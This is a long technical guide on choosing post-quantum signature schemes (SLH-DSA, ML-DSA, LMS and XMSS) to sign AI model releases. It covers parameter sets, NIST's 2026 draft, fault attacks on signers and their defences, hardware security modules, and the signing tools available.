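Valsorda calls composite signatures that join ML-DSA with RSA or elliptic curves "a net negative", but in December he advised OpenSSH users to switch to a key type that combines ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519. His objection applies less to combining ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, because neither scheme is about to become obsolete.

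Simon Josefsson considered combining SLH-DSA with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, the best near-term option for protecting software over the long term, although he knew of no practical tool that offered it. Obenour (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, quotes his message and Lang's reply that hash functions are already well understood. Lang added that an Ed25519 key and signature are so small that including them would add very little to the size of an SLH-DSA signature. They would still guard against a bug in new SLH-DSA software, but the December warning has reduced even that benefit.

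Elliptic curves and lattices are also less independent than they seemed. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reported that after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, researchers in Bochum derived a subexponential attack on elliptic curves as well. One discovery won't necessarily break both in practice, but pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA is closer to what CIRG means by combining different mathematical foundations.

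### Four publishers and their choices

SLH-DSA is the better choice for **a frontier release that people will use for years**. The company signs one manifest, and others copy the model to servers that the company doesn't control, so it couldn't withdraw an old key quickly if a better lattice attack appeared in 2033. A break of ML-DSA may be unlikely, but protecting against one adds only a fifth of a second and a few kilobytes. If some customers' rules require an ML-DSA-87 signature, the company should add one and tell everyone else to require both signatures.

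The benefit disappears if users obtain the SLH-DSA public key through a certificate signed with ML-DSA, because an attacker who breaks ML-DSA can issue a false certificate for their own key. The company should therefore distribute the 32-byte key directly or use a certificate chain signed entirely with SLH-DSA.

**A model hub that signs 10,000 uploads a day.** The hub's signature confirms which files it received, and its own download software checks it. The signing times on the AMD laptop give these totals for a single processor core:

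| Scheme | Signing one day's uploads | Signatures per day | Signing a year's uploads again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 11 seconds | 24 MB | 67 minutes |
| ML-DSA-87 | about 10 seconds | 46 MB | about an hour |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 minutes | 79 MB | 8 days |

SLH-DSA is practical even here, but a burst of uploads would need more cores, and the hub gains less from it. The hub controls both signing and verification, so it can change the algorithm in its download software, sign all the stored manifests again, and withdraw the old key. If it has kept the manifests safe, it doesn't have to hash the models again. ML-DSA therefore suits the hub well. CIRG advises using the highest practical security level, which here would be ML-DSA-87. This adds only 22 megabytes a day compared with ML-DSA-44.

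The argument for ML-DSA is much weaker if the hub can't update old copies of its download software. In that case, the hub could also use SLH-DSA to sign a daily list of manifests, which would add one signature a day.

**A maker of edge devices with a fixed verifying key.** Suppose a company sells cameras that run a small vision model, stay in use for 15 years, and hold the key for checking model updates in permanent memory. This is the strongest of the four cases for SLH-DSA, because an attacker who could forge signatures under that key could send altered models to every camera, and the company could respond only by replacing hardware.

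SLH-DSA's short public key is convenient but doesn't decide the choice, because the company could store a 32-byte digest of an ML-DSA key and send the full key with each update. Speed doesn't decide it either, because even very small boards verify a 128s signature quickly. The company could require both signatures, but then losing either private key would end updates for every camera already sold. Unless a customer demands ML-DSA, SLH-DSA alone is simpler and relies on fewer assumptions.

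**A supplier to US national security systems** has to sign with ML-DSA-87 under CNSA 2.0. It also has to replace the SHA-256 digests that signing tools commonly put in the manifest with SHA-384 or SHA-512 digests, because CNSA 2.0 doesn't approve SHA-256. LMS or XMSS may be an alternative if the customer agrees that a model counts as software.

For other customers, the supplier can add an SLH-DSA signature to the same release, covering the same manifest, in a separate file that the national security customer ignores. The national security customer still relies on ML-DSA alone, so the supplier should keep the original files and a plan for signing them again.

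## Choosing a parameter set, and keys that sign rarely

The 12 parameter sets in FIPS 205 cover three security categories, each with an "s" and an "f" version for SHA-2 and for SHAKE. During drafting, some commenters asked NIST to remove a few sets, and others asked for smaller signatures. NIST announced in *Updates for FIPS 205* that it would keep all 12, because commenters disagreed on which to remove, and that a separate document would cover sets with smaller signatures.

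### 128s, 128f and the higher categories

Model publishers sign rarely and their users verify often, which favours the "s" sets. Even with 128s, one core of the AMD laptop could make about 450,000 signatures a day. 128f is useful when there are many signatures to make and someone has to wait for each one, or when the key is on a slow device. A security chip that makes a million hash calls per second needs 2.2 seconds for a 128s signature and 0.1 seconds for a 128f one.

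A higher security category also adds little overhead for a large model. Compared with 128s, 192s adds 8 kilobytes and roughly 0.14 seconds, and 256s adds 22 kilobytes and roughly 0.1 seconds. The manifest then needs longer digests to match the higher category.

The best reason to choose category 3 is its larger security margin. The 2022 attack on the category 5 sets removed about 40 bits of security. If a future attack did the same to a 128-bit set, breaking it would take 2^88 hashes, which all the world's Bitcoin miners could compute in about three and a half days at their 2025 rate. A 192-bit set would still have 152 bits of security.

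Ericsson, the telecoms equipment maker, considers category 1 sufficient for industry. In a reply to Dang's *NIST requests feedback on additional SLH-DSA(Sphincs+) parameter set(s) for standardization* (2025), it wrote that it trusts SLH-DSA-SHAKE-128 more than 3072-bit RSA, even against attackers with ordinary computers. In *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026), Ericsson blames misconceptions about Grover's algorithm for buyers' reluctance to use category 1, and suggests that NIST promise to keep the category approved until at least 2060.

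Some buyers may still require more than category 1. In the same discussion with Dang, Arne Padmos expected European guidance to accept SLH-DSA at category 3 but considered category 1 an open question. 128s is a sensible default, and 192s is worth its small overhead for a key that has to last decades or for customers whose rules are unsettled.

### Why a lower limit makes a shorter signature

All 12 parameter sets keep their full strength for up to 2^64 signatures per key, far more than anyone makes. As an extreme example, John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson noted in the discussion that Cloudflare handled an average of 46 million web requests per second in 2023. Signing every request at that rate with a single key for 90 days would have produced about 2^48 signatures.

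The signature limit determines the height of the hypertree. 128s has 2^63 FORS keys, so 2^64 signatures use each key twice on average. For 2^24 signatures (16,777,216), 2^22 FORS keys are enough, even though each is then used four times on average. The signer can build 22 levels as a single tree, so each SLH-DSA signature contains one WOTS+ signature instead of seven.

NIST's September 2025 proposal, which Dang called rls128cs1, uses such a tree. It has six FORS trees of height 24, and each WOTS+ chain signs two bits instead of four. Shorter chains make verification faster, but a WOTS+ key then needs 68 of them. The formula for signature size gives:

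| Part of the signature | 128s (bytes) | rls128cs1 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 16 | 16 |
| FORS secrets and paths | 2,912 | 2,400 |
| WOTS+ chain values | 3,920 | 1,088 |
| Paths in the XMSS trees | 1,008 | 352 |
| Total | 7,856 | 3,856 |

An rls128cs1 signature and its 32-byte public key together take 3,888 bytes. An ML-DSA-44 signature and key take 3,732 bytes, so the usual size advantage of lattice signatures almost disappears when the key is sent with the signature.

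In exchange, the signer has to generate 4.2 million WOTS+ keys for the tree, which takes 1.15 billion hash calls. The FORS trees take another 302 million, for a total of 1.45 billion, about 664 times the work of a 128s signature.

### NIST's draft of April 2026

*Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), published on 13 April as draft SP 800-230, sets out the proposal. It adds six parameter sets, one with SHA-2 and one with SHAKE for each of the three categories. Their names end in 24, as in SLH-DSA-SHA2-128-24. That set has the same parameters as rls128cs1.

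| Draft set | Signature (bytes) | Size relative to the "s" set | Hash calls to sign | Hash calls to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-24 | 3,856 | 49% | 1.45 billion | 311 |
| 192-24 | 7,752 | 48% | 2.03 billion | 526 |
| 256-24 | 14,944 | 50% | 2.33 billion | 602 |

The draft restricts these sets to uses such as signing software, firmware and certificates, and does not approve them for general purposes. Users must evaluate their systems thoroughly to make sure that no key is ever used for more than 2^24 signatures.

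Comments closed on 12 June 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Until it does, FIPS 205 approves only the original 12 sets, and a publisher who adopts a draft set risks having to replace it.

NIST also examined other limits. The table shows the smallest signature that Dang found at each limit with signing work similar to 128s, next to the set NIST chose:

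| Limit per key | Signature (bytes) | Hash calls to sign | Hash calls to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^64 (128s) | 7,856 | 2.19 million | 2,214 |
| 2^30 | 4,464 | 2.07 million | 3,260 |
| 2^16 | 3,456 | 2.02 million | 7,078 |
| 2^24 (128-24) | 3,856 | 1.45 billion | 311 |

The 2^30 option would suit a model publisher better than the one NIST chose. Its signature is only 608 bytes longer than 128-24's and takes about as long to make as a 128s signature. Ericsson asked for such a set for automated builds, where a few thousand signatures a day could reach 2^20 within a year or two and slow signing would delay every build. NIST set the 2^30 option aside to keep the number of sets small and asked whether the demand was common. It set 2^16 aside partly because a low limit is easier to exceed and therefore riskier.

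Makers of small devices had the opposite priority. Jade Philipoom of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, wrote that its chips verify two or three signatures at every boot. Booting should take milliseconds, and verification accounts for most of that time. Signing speed didn't matter to her. PQShield, a British cryptography company, saw a benefit in slow signing because it would discourage developers from using these parameter sets in systems that sign often.

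### Signing time beside a large model

At the AMD laptop's speed, a 128-24 signature takes about 127 seconds. If the signer stores the XMSS tree, only the FORS trees remain to be built, and the ratio to 128s falls from 664 to 138. The table compares these times with the 114 seconds that it takes to hash a 140-gigabyte model at 1.23 gigabytes per second:

| Signature | Signing on the AMD laptop | Share of hashing and signing | At a million hash calls per second |
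|---|---|---|---|
| 128s | 0.19 s | 0.17% | 2.2 s |
| 128-24, tree stored | 26 s | 19% | 5 minutes |
| 128-24, nothing stored | 127 s | 53% | 24 minutes |

Without stored values, signing takes longer than hashing the model, unless the publisher uses more cores or vector instructions.

The signer doesn't have to store the whole tree. *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026) proposes keeping only the 256 nodes eight levels below the root, which take 4 kilobytes for 128-24. The signer then rebuilds only the subtree that contains the chosen leaf, which has 16,384 WOTS+ keys, and computes the rest of the path from the stored nodes. Signing this way takes about 307 million hash calls, only slightly more than with the whole tree stored.

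Fluhrer also designed new parameter sets around this trick. His category 1 set has a tree of height 28, a 3,664-byte signature, and FORS trees that take 38 million hash calls. With 32 kilobytes of stored nodes, signing takes 74 million calls, or 6.4 seconds on the laptop. Key generation, however, takes about 74 billion calls, or nearly two hours on one core of the same laptop. Fluhrer acknowledged that his proposal might have come too late for the standard.

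For a large model, this effort brings little benefit. A 128-24 signature saves 4,000 bytes per copy, so a million downloads save 4 gigabytes in total, less than 3% of the size of one copy of the model. Each user's signature check is about 0.17 milliseconds faster, but the user must first spend nearly two minutes hashing the model.

The savings matter more for certificates and small devices. Ericsson reports that it uses a root key for only about ten signatures over the key's lifetime, and an intermediate key for about twenty. These certificates may accompany every signed file for years, so even 24 minutes of signing could be worthwhile. A company whose cameras check a small vision model at every start could also benefit, since it signs a few updates a year and the cameras verify them thousands of times.

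### What happens past the limit

A publisher signing 1,000 times a day would take about 46 years to reach 2^24 signatures. A hub that signs 10,000 uploads a day would take 4.6 years and would need at least three laptop cores running continuously, even with the tree stored, so these sets are a poor choice for it.

Exceeding the limit weakens the key gradually, as it does with the original sets. The forgery formula of Fluhrer and Dang gives these strengths for 128-24:

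| Signatures under one key | Average per FORS key | Time at 1,000 a day | Strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 | 4 | 46 years | 128 |
| 2^25 | 8 | 92 years | 124 |
| 2^26 | 16 | 184 years | 119 |
| 2^27.25 | 38 | 437 years | 112 |
| 2^30 | 256 | 2,900 years | 96 |

The key still has 112 bits of strength after about 160 million signatures, more than nine times the limit. NIST chose this set partly for that margin. It also considered two alternatives with shorter signatures, but they would lose strength sooner. Ericsson and OpenTitan saw little value in the extra protection. Ericsson argued that someone using a manual signing process could exceed the limit only deliberately, which would mean the signing authority was already compromised.

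A publisher still has to count signatures across every copy of the key, including copies on other servers and restored backups. The count can be approximate, because missing a thousand signatures has no measurable effect. PQShield considers this "state-light" counting much more robust than the record that a stateful scheme needs.

Slow signing can't replace the counter, because with the tree stored, one laptop core could reach the limit in 14 years of continuous work, and 16 cores could reach it in less than a year. The draft says that storing values does not affect the algorithm's security. Ericsson asked NIST to add that storing them does affect how fast a signer can reach the limit, so users should consider it in their evaluation.

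### Smaller signatures outside the standard

One way to shorten signatures further is to remove the checksum from WOTS+, as SPHINCS+C, a research design from 2022, does. The signer hashes the value being signed together with a counter, trying different counters until the digits of the hash add up to a fixed number. Because every valid signature then has the same digit sum, an attacker can't raise one digit without lowering another, so the checksum chains are unnecessary.

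For a 128s key, the 32 digits add up to their most likely total about once in 65 tries, so the search takes very little computation. Dropping three chains from each of the seven WOTS+ signatures saves 336 bytes, minus a few for the counters, or about 4% of the signature.

Fluhrer and Dang left this method out of their proposals because it changes the algorithm and not just its parameters. They also left out a second idea, in which the signer must do a large computation before learning which FORS key to use. A forger would have to repeat that computation for every attempt, so the FORS trees could be smaller.

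*SLH-DSA non-standard chain lengths* (conduition, 2026) asked NIST for a small adjustment to allow other chain lengths, and Dustin Moody replied on 2 June that NIST had no plans to revise FIPS 205. A model publisher who used a research variant would save a few hundred bytes but would have to supply every user with special verification software.

### LMS and XMSS

LMS (Leighton-Micali Signature) and XMSS are stateful schemes with similar structures. Their signatures are short and signing is fast because the signer uses leaves in order instead of picking them at random, and so doesn't need FORS or an enormous hypertree. Both can stack trees in layers to allow more signatures.

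The signature sizes and verification times below come from wolfSSL. The numbers of signatures follow from the tree heights:

| Scheme | Signatures per key | Signature (bytes) | Verifying (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, two layers of height 10, 4 bits per chain | 2^20 | 5,076 | 0.22 |
| LMS, three layers of height 5, 8 bits per chain | 2^15 | 3,992 | 2.64 |
| XMSS, one tree of height 10, 32-byte values | 1,024 | 2,500 | 0.55 |
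| XMSS, one tree of height 10, 24-byte values | 1,024 | 1,492 | 0.53 |
| XMSS, two layers of height 10, 24-byte values | 2^20 | 2,955 | 1.06 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 2^64 | 7,856 | 2.46 |

Signing is fast if the signer stores the tree, because then the signer only has to compute a one-time signature and copy the path, which takes at most a few thousand hash calls. Key generation is slow because the signer has to build at least one complete tree.

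SP 800-230 would remove much of the advantage that LMS and XMSS have in verification. 128-24 needs about a seventh of the hash calls of 128s, so it should take around 0.35 milliseconds in the same test. That is faster than XMSS and close to the faster LMS set. Its signature is 3,856 bytes, and the signer doesn't have to keep a record of used leaves.

LMS and XMSS also give weaker protection against a dishonest key owner who wants one signature to be valid for two models. In the discussion following Moody (2024), *Update on SP 800-208*, Mattsson quoted Cloudflare's figure of 96 bits of security against this attack for an LMS parameter set that has 192 bits against outsiders. All Bitcoin miners together, at their 2025 rate, would take about two and a half years to compute 2^96 hashes, compared with nearly two million years for the equivalent attack on 128s.

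### How one repeated index permits a forgery

The signer tracks used leaves with a counter, usually called the index. If the signer uses the same index for two manifests, an attacker can forge signatures, as in the earlier example with four chains. With a real key, the attacker has to search for a forgery, but the search is short.

An XMSS key with 32-byte values signs 64 message digits and three checksum digits. The attacker writes a manifest for his altered model, adds a field he can vary, and hashes different versions. He needs a version in which every digit is at least as high as the lower of the two already signed on that chain. Averaged over all possible pairs of signatures, a random version meets this condition for the 64 message digits about once in ten billion tries.

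The checksum digits lengthen the search by an amount that varies widely between pairs of signatures. For many pairs, the attacker still needs well under 2^60 hashes, which is feasible, whereas the scheme is supposed to require about 2^256. A third signature under the same index would shorten the search much further.

Cloning a machine can repeat an index, just as restoring an old backup can, and it's easier to overlook. Suppose a publisher saves an image of its signing server when the index is 500. On a busy release day, the cloud platform starts three workers from that image. Each worker signs its first model with index 500, its second with 501, and so on, with nothing to indicate that the other workers exist.

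The same thing can happen when a virtual machine returns to a snapshot after a crash, or when a standby server takes over before the latest index has reached it. Each signature includes its index, so an attacker only has to collect the published signatures and look for two with the same one.

SLH-DSA has no index to repeat, and IETF's *SLH-DSA Signature Algorithm in CMS* (2025) calls it "much less fragile" for this reason.

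### What SP 800-208 requires

NIST approved LMS and XMSS in 2020 in SP 800-208. To prevent repeated indices, SP 800-208 requires the signer to generate the key and sign inside a hardware security module (HSM), a device that keeps keys in protected hardware. The HSM must not let anyone export the private key, so a publisher can't make an ordinary backup and loses the key if the device fails.

Sigstore describes these schemes as "very difficult" to implement safely. Its timeline incorrectly marks SP 800-208 as superseded; FIPS 205 lists it among the standards that federal agencies may use.

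The export ban has discouraged companies that were otherwise interested. Ericsson had planned to use LMS or XMSS, and Mattsson wrote that the ban "killed these plans". Moody announced in November 2024 that NIST would revise SP 800-208 to permit export with safeguards. In comments in May 2026, Ericsson still described the ban as a requirement and asked NIST to recommend stateless signatures in general.

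Engineers disagree about the right safeguards. Sebastien Riou of PQShield proposed separating the secret seeds from the index. The publisher could back up the seeds like any other key, and since the index isn't secret, several devices could check it. Simo Sorce of Red Hat objected that separating them makes it easier to use the seeds with the wrong index. The scheme would also need all the HSMs to stay online, so the failure of any one could stop signing.

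Sorce preferred to divide the indices among the devices in advance. With a key that allows 2^20 signatures, for example, a publisher could assign indices 0 to 999 to the first HSM and 1,000 to 1,999 to the second, then give each device a new block when it runs out. The devices can then sign without contacting each other. If one fails, the publisher never reassigns its remaining indices, and so loses fewer than 1,000 out of about a million.

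Sorce also asked why anyone should make LMS easier to use now that SLH-DSA exists. Jeff Andersen, another participant, answered that CNSA 2.0 doesn't allow stateless hash-based schemes. For publishers not bound by CNSA 2.0, there is no good reason to make LMS easier to use unless their devices can't handle SLH-DSA.

### Firmware and model pipelines

LMS and XMSS suit firmware signing. A manufacturer may release a few versions a year, and staff can take each one to a single HSM in a locked room. With so few signatures, they can check the index by hand every time. The devices have little storage and verify at every boot, so saving 5 kilobytes and 2 milliseconds is valuable. Some have an LMS or XMSS verifier in permanent memory and can't switch to another scheme.

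Model releases usually come from automated pipelines on rented servers. The platform creates workers for a job and deletes them afterwards, and several teams may publish models at the same time. Every worker would need access to the same HSM or its own block of indices, and for a large model the publisher would gain almost nothing in return.

Some edge devices have a boot program that accepts only LMS signatures. Their manufacturer can include the model's manifest in the firmware image and sign both in the same supervised procedure. The model pipeline then needs no access to the LMS key, and the publisher can still sign the model's public release with 128s.

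## Protecting the signing key and catching faulty signatures

The security proof for SLH-DSA assumes that the signer keeps the private key secret and computes every hash correctly. Key theft threatens every signature scheme, but SLH-DSA is also unusually sensitive to computing errors. One wrong bit during signing can let an attacker forge signatures on manifests of his choice without learning the private key.

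### How one wrong tree root leads to a forgery

A WOTS+ key above the lowest layer of the hypertree stays safe because it signs the same tree root every time. If an error changes that root once, the key signs a second value.

An attacker who has both signatures knows more of the key's hash chain values than either signature reveals alone. He generates trees until he finds one whose root he can sign with those values, then substitutes it for the genuine tree in the hypertree. He knows every secret key in the new tree and below it, so he can sign any manifest whose digest selects a path through that tree. He also chooses the randomizer R, so he can try different values until the digest selects such a path.

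A faulty signature usually still verifies. Suppose a memory error changes leaf K3 while the signer is using its neighbour K2. The signer hashes K2 with the wrong K3, which makes the root wrong, and signs that root. It also copies the wrong K3 into the authentication path, so the verifier computes the same wrong root and finds a valid signature on it.

*Grafting Trees* (Castelnovi, Martinelli and Prest, 2018) describes a theoretical fault attack on the SPHINCS family. With one correct and one faulty signature, an attacker can forge signatures using about 2^34 hash calls per message, which a current graphics card can compute in under a second. About 75 faulty signatures under the same WOTS+ key reveal almost all of that key, so the attacker hardly needs to search.

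### From voltage glitches to Rowhammer

Genêt, Kannwischer and colleagues carried out the first practical attack the same year, in *Practical Fault Injection Attacks on SPHINCS* (2018). They briefly disturbed the supply voltage of an Arduino Due, a cheap microcontroller board, while it signed, and collected enough faulty signatures for a forgery within seconds. In 2020 Amiet, Leuenberger and colleagues, in *FPGA-based SPHINCS+ Implementations*, did the same to a signing circuit on a programmable chip. They needed 74 faulty signatures on average, almost exactly the predicted number, and about 70 seconds to extract a whole WOTS+ key. For simplicity, they assumed that the chip signs the same message repeatedly without fresh randomness.

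Those attackers had physical access to the device, but *SLasH-DSA* (Boy, Purnal and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only software. It uses Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that lets one program flip bits in another program's memory by very rapidly reading neighbouring rows of memory cells. The target was OpenSSL 3.5.1 on a desktop computer with an Intel i5-6400 processor and a single DDR4 memory module. The attacking program had ordinary user rights, but it ran on the same processor core as the signing server, could influence when the server allocated memory, and could request signatures continuously. It also slowed the server with competing processes so that the vulnerable values stayed in memory longer.

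Boy and colleagues completed forgeries against three parameter sets:

| Parameter set | Signing mode | Time spent flipping bits | Signatures collected | Faulty | Computing time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAKE-128f | deterministic | 1 hour | 1,683 | 3 | 2.5 minutes |
| SHA2-128s | hedged | 8 hours | 1,503 | 37 | 63 minutes |
| SHAKE-192f | hedged | 8 hours | 4,137 | 209 | 24 minutes |

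Hedged signing, the default mode, uses fresh random bytes to compute R, while deterministic signing omits them. The paper's conclusion extends the attack to all NIST security levels, but gives only estimated costs for category 5. By those estimates, attacking SHA2-256s in hedged mode would take about 2^51.6 hashes, or about six hours at the SHA-256 speed that Boy and colleagues measured on one RTX 4090. Choosing a higher security category therefore doesn't remove the need to compute signatures correctly.

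The researchers reported the attack to OpenSSL in August 2025. Its security team replied that fault attacks are outside OpenSSL's threat model, so protecting against them is up to whoever runs the signer.

A model publisher can avoid most of the conditions this experiment needed. A publisher that signs one release a day would take more than four years to produce 1,503 signatures, and a dedicated signing machine doesn't run other people's programs. The experiment's conditions are much closer to those of a model hub that signs uploads on request on a shared server.

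Errors also happen by accident. *On Protecting SPHINCS+ Against Fault Attacks* (Genêt, 2023) cites a study of Google's servers that found 25,000 to 70,000 memory errors per billion hours for each megabit, and argues that such errors will eventually affect real users. If the signer keeps 10 kilobytes of sensitive values in memory for 0.2 seconds, the higher rate gives about one error in three billion signatures. A defective memory module can produce errors far more often than this average. But even if one of 100 published 128s signatures contained a random fault, the attacker would have only about a 2% chance of getting a usable pair, because hedged signatures rarely share a WOTS+ key below the top layer.

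### Testing the defences

The costs below are for 128s on the AMD laptop:

| Defence | Faults it stops | Faults it misses | Extra signing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before release | errors in the top tree | nearly all the exploitable ones | about 0.2 ms |
| Compute twice and compare | any error in only one run | the same error in both runs | about 191 ms |
| Store the top layer's WOTS+ signatures | wrong roots just below the top tree, if the signer also verifies | errors further down | none, after 13 seconds of preparation |
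| Error-correcting memory | single flipped bits in memory | some multiple flips, processor and power faults | almost none |
| Hedged randomness | deliberate reuse of keys low in the hypertree | reuse near the top | almost none |

**Verification** is the weakest check for faulty signatures. Genêt counted the hash calls in which an error would help an attacker and those in which the signature would still pass. For the parameter sets proposed at the time, 92 to 97% of random faults were exploitable. The same count for the final 128s set gives 87%, and 99.8% of those faults produce a signature that verifies, compared with 88% for 128f. Verification is still worth doing because it takes only a fraction of a millisecond and catches a damaged private key or a broken top tree.

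**Computing twice** works much better. Genêt recommends it for every deployment, even firmware signing, but says that doubling the signing time greatly reduces performance. For a 140-gigabyte model, signing's share of the total time rises only from 0.17% to 0.33%, so a publisher has little reason to skip it.

Both runs must use the same random bytes, or the two signatures will differ even without a fault. If the signatures don't match, the signer must destroy both. A program that writes rejected signatures to an error log may be storing the pair that an attacker needs.

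To catch every fault, the second run has to repeat the whole calculation. When Amiet and colleagues duplicated only the hash circuit on their chip, they detected 20% of the faults. To detect all of them, they needed a second copy of the entire signing circuit.

A precise attacker can also repeat the same fault in both runs. In a simulation in *Attacking and Protecting SLH-DSA against Fault Injections* (Prest and Thillard, 2024), this defeated plain double computation every time. Prest and Thillard then shuffled the order of 168 hash calls so that the attacker couldn't tell when the same call would recur. With shuffling, the attack succeeded in 55 of 10,000 attempts with two runs and in 2 of 200,000 with three. Shuffling helps least near a tree's root, where there are few calls to shuffle. *A Scalable Fault Countermeasure for SLH-DSA* (Azouaoui, Schneider and Verbakel, 2026) proposes a newer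 method that trades memory and speed against resistance to faults.

The signer can compute the upper signatures once, store them, and copy them afterwards. If the signer later gets a tree root wrong, the stored signature doesn't match it, and verification fails as it should. For 128s, storing the top layer takes 295 kilobytes, and building it takes 147 million hash calls. Storing the top two layers takes 151 megabytes, and building them takes nearly two hours on one core.

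Genêt found that storing the top layer's signatures does not adequately protect against an attacker who can request many signatures. He caused clock errors in a microcontroller running part of the strongest SPHINCS+ parameter set, treating the top layer's signatures as already stored. In all five trials, 1,024 requests exposed at least one WOTS+ key in the next layer. When he tested a cache that held two thirds of the top layer's signatures and replaced old entries with new ones, 512 requests were enough to expose a key in all ten trials.

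A publisher who signs 1,000 releases can keep a record of every signature. While verifying a new 128s signature, the publisher's software can record the seven values that its WOTS+ keys signed, which take about 120 bytes with their positions. If one of those keys signed a different value in an earlier release, the software withholds the new signature, so an attacker never sees both. The check works with any signing device. Losing this record removes only an extra safeguard, unlike losing the record in LMS or XMSS.

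**Error-correcting memory** typically repairs one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detects two. It is a sensible precaution against accidental flips, but researchers have bypassed it with Rowhammer and have also flipped bits in newer DDR5 modules. It does not protect against errors inside the processor.

Hedged randomness makes each signature's path unpredictable, even when an attacker submits the same manifest repeatedly. But the top layer of 128s has only 512 WOTS+ keys, so signatures soon reuse some of them, and two of the three forgeries by Boy and colleagues succeeded in hedged mode. Hedging is the right default for a service that signs what others submit. A publisher who controls every request can reasonably choose deterministic signing to compare two outputs from a device that doesn't accept outside random bytes.

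### Power, timing and the comparison with ML-DSA

Timing reveals little about an SLH-DSA key, because signing performs the same sequence of operations whatever the secret values are, and the tree positions it uses are public.

Leakage through power consumption is a greater concern on small devices. A single 128s signature hashes SK.seed together with 182,784 different known addresses, so someone who can measure the chip's power use gets many observations of the same secret to analyse statistically. Chip designers counter this by splitting secrets into random shares, which slows signing considerably. The risk is much lower for a publisher who keeps the signer in a locked room.

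SLH-DSA is easier to implement correctly than ML-DSA because most of its code is repeated hashing. A mistake in ML-DSA's polynomial arithmetic, rounding or rejection of unsafe candidate signatures can leak the key. Both schemes tolerate a failed random number generator during signing because they also derive their randomness from the private key and the message.

Resistance to faults is harder to compare. In 2023 Genêt judged SPHINCS+ the most sensitive to faults of NIST's selected signature schemes. The fault attack known at the time against Dilithium needed both a correct and a faulty signature on the same message. Its discoverers suggested verification or randomness as defences.

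Later work has narrowed the gap between SLH-DSA and ML-DSA in their exposure to faults. *A Single-Trace Fault Injection Attack on Hedged Module Lattice Digital Signature Algorithm* (Jendral, Preuß Mattsson and Dubrova, 2024) describes an attack on ML-DSA with its randomness switched on. Azevedo Oliveira describes how one fault can cut short the generation of the mask that hides the private key. He suggests shuffling as a defence, but eShard, a security testing company, reviews an attack on ML-DSA's public parameters that gets around shuffling with moderately more signatures. Rowhammer attacks also exist against Dilithium and Falcon. SLH-DSA is still more exposed because it has two million hash calls to compute correctly, but ML-DSA also needs protection against faults.

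### Where to keep the key

A hardware security module (HSM) doesn't reveal the private key to the computer that requests signatures, but an intruder on that computer may still be able to request them. The publisher therefore also needs an approval step. A second module can hold a backup copy of the key.

Vendors have generally prioritized ML-DSA over SLH-DSA. Google's Cloud KMS, which stores keys and signs with them, added SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s and ML-DSA-65 in February 2025, initially as a preview with keys held in software. Amazon added post-quantum signatures to AWS KMS that June, with all three ML-DSA parameter sets but not SLH-DSA. Entrust announced support for both schemes in its nShield 5 modules in 2025. Firmware updates can change what a product supports, so a buyer should ask which parameter sets the current version supports and whether the keys are held in hardware.

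Signing time depends on the hardware inside the HSM. The circuit that Amiet and colleagues built with the HSM maker Securosys takes 12.4 milliseconds to sign with the SHAKE version of 128s and 1 millisecond with 128f. A module that makes only a million hash calls per second would take 4.4 seconds to compute a 128s signature twice. That is acceptable for a model release, but a hub might need the faster hardware.

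Services also limit message size. AWS KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes, less than the 6-kilobyte manifest of a 40-file model. With ML-DSA, the publisher can reduce the manifest to 64 bytes before sending it to the service, but with pure SLH-DSA the service must receive the whole manifest. A service with this limit would have to offer the pre-hash version, or the publisher would have to sign a short statement containing the manifest's digest.

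US agencies and many companies require a module with FIPS 140 validation. An accredited laboratory tests the module against FIPS 140-3, and the certificate applies to particular firmware versions. The module's SLH-DSA implementation must pass NIST's algorithm tests, and the module must pass a known-answer test before it first uses the algorithm. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to its historical list.

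For SLH-DSA-128s, NIST requires the random number generator that creates the key to have at least 128 bits of security strength. The module must erase sensitive intermediate values as soon as it no longer needs them. It also shouldn't let applications call WOTS+ directly, because a program could then make one WOTS+ key sign two different values, which would do the same damage as a fault.

FIPS 140-3 validation doesn't prove that a module withstands fault attacks. The known-answer test runs before signing, so it can't detect an error that occurs later, and the standard explicitly requires protection against induced faults only at Level 4, the highest. Many commercial HSMs are certified at Level 3.

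A publisher without a suitable HSM can sign on a dedicated computer that never connects to a network. The publisher carries the manifest in and the signature out, and keeps the key encrypted between signings. This protects the key less well than an HSM if someone steals the machine, but the publisher controls both runs of the signing calculation and can use a different library for each.

### A checklist for a signing setup

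1. Can anyone else run programs on the signing machine? If so, move the key.
2. Who can request a signature, and how often? A release key should need human approval and refuse unexplained bursts of requests.
3. Does the signer compute the whole signature twice with the same random bytes? Ask an HSM vendor for this in writing, and ask whether the module shuffles its operations.
4. Does the signer destroy both results after a mismatch, including copies in logs and crash reports?
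5. Does a separate program verify each signature and compare its WOTS+ values with those in earlier releases?
6. Does the FIPS 140-3 certificate cover SLH-DSA, the chosen parameter set and the installed firmware?
7. Has someone restored the backup key on a second device and checked that it recomputes the published PK.root?
8. Is there a replacement key that users' software already knows how to accept? If two conflicting signatures are already public, signing the releases again with the old key doesn't help.

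## Signing, publishing and verifying with the tools of 2026

A publisher can sign a model with SLH-DSA today, but needs a general signing tool. The OpenSSF model-signing library, which Sigstore maintains, supports neither ML-DSA nor SLH-DSA in any release up to 1.1.1. That version came out in October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026.

### Which tools accept which algorithms

The library can sign with the publisher's own key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore's online service, which is the default. The publisher's own key must be an elliptic-curve key and, according to Sigstore, a key in a security device must use the NIST curve P-256, P-384 or P-521. The library's instructions create a P-256 key, the size that Valsorda believes is broken, so a publisher who follows them should at least substitute P-384.

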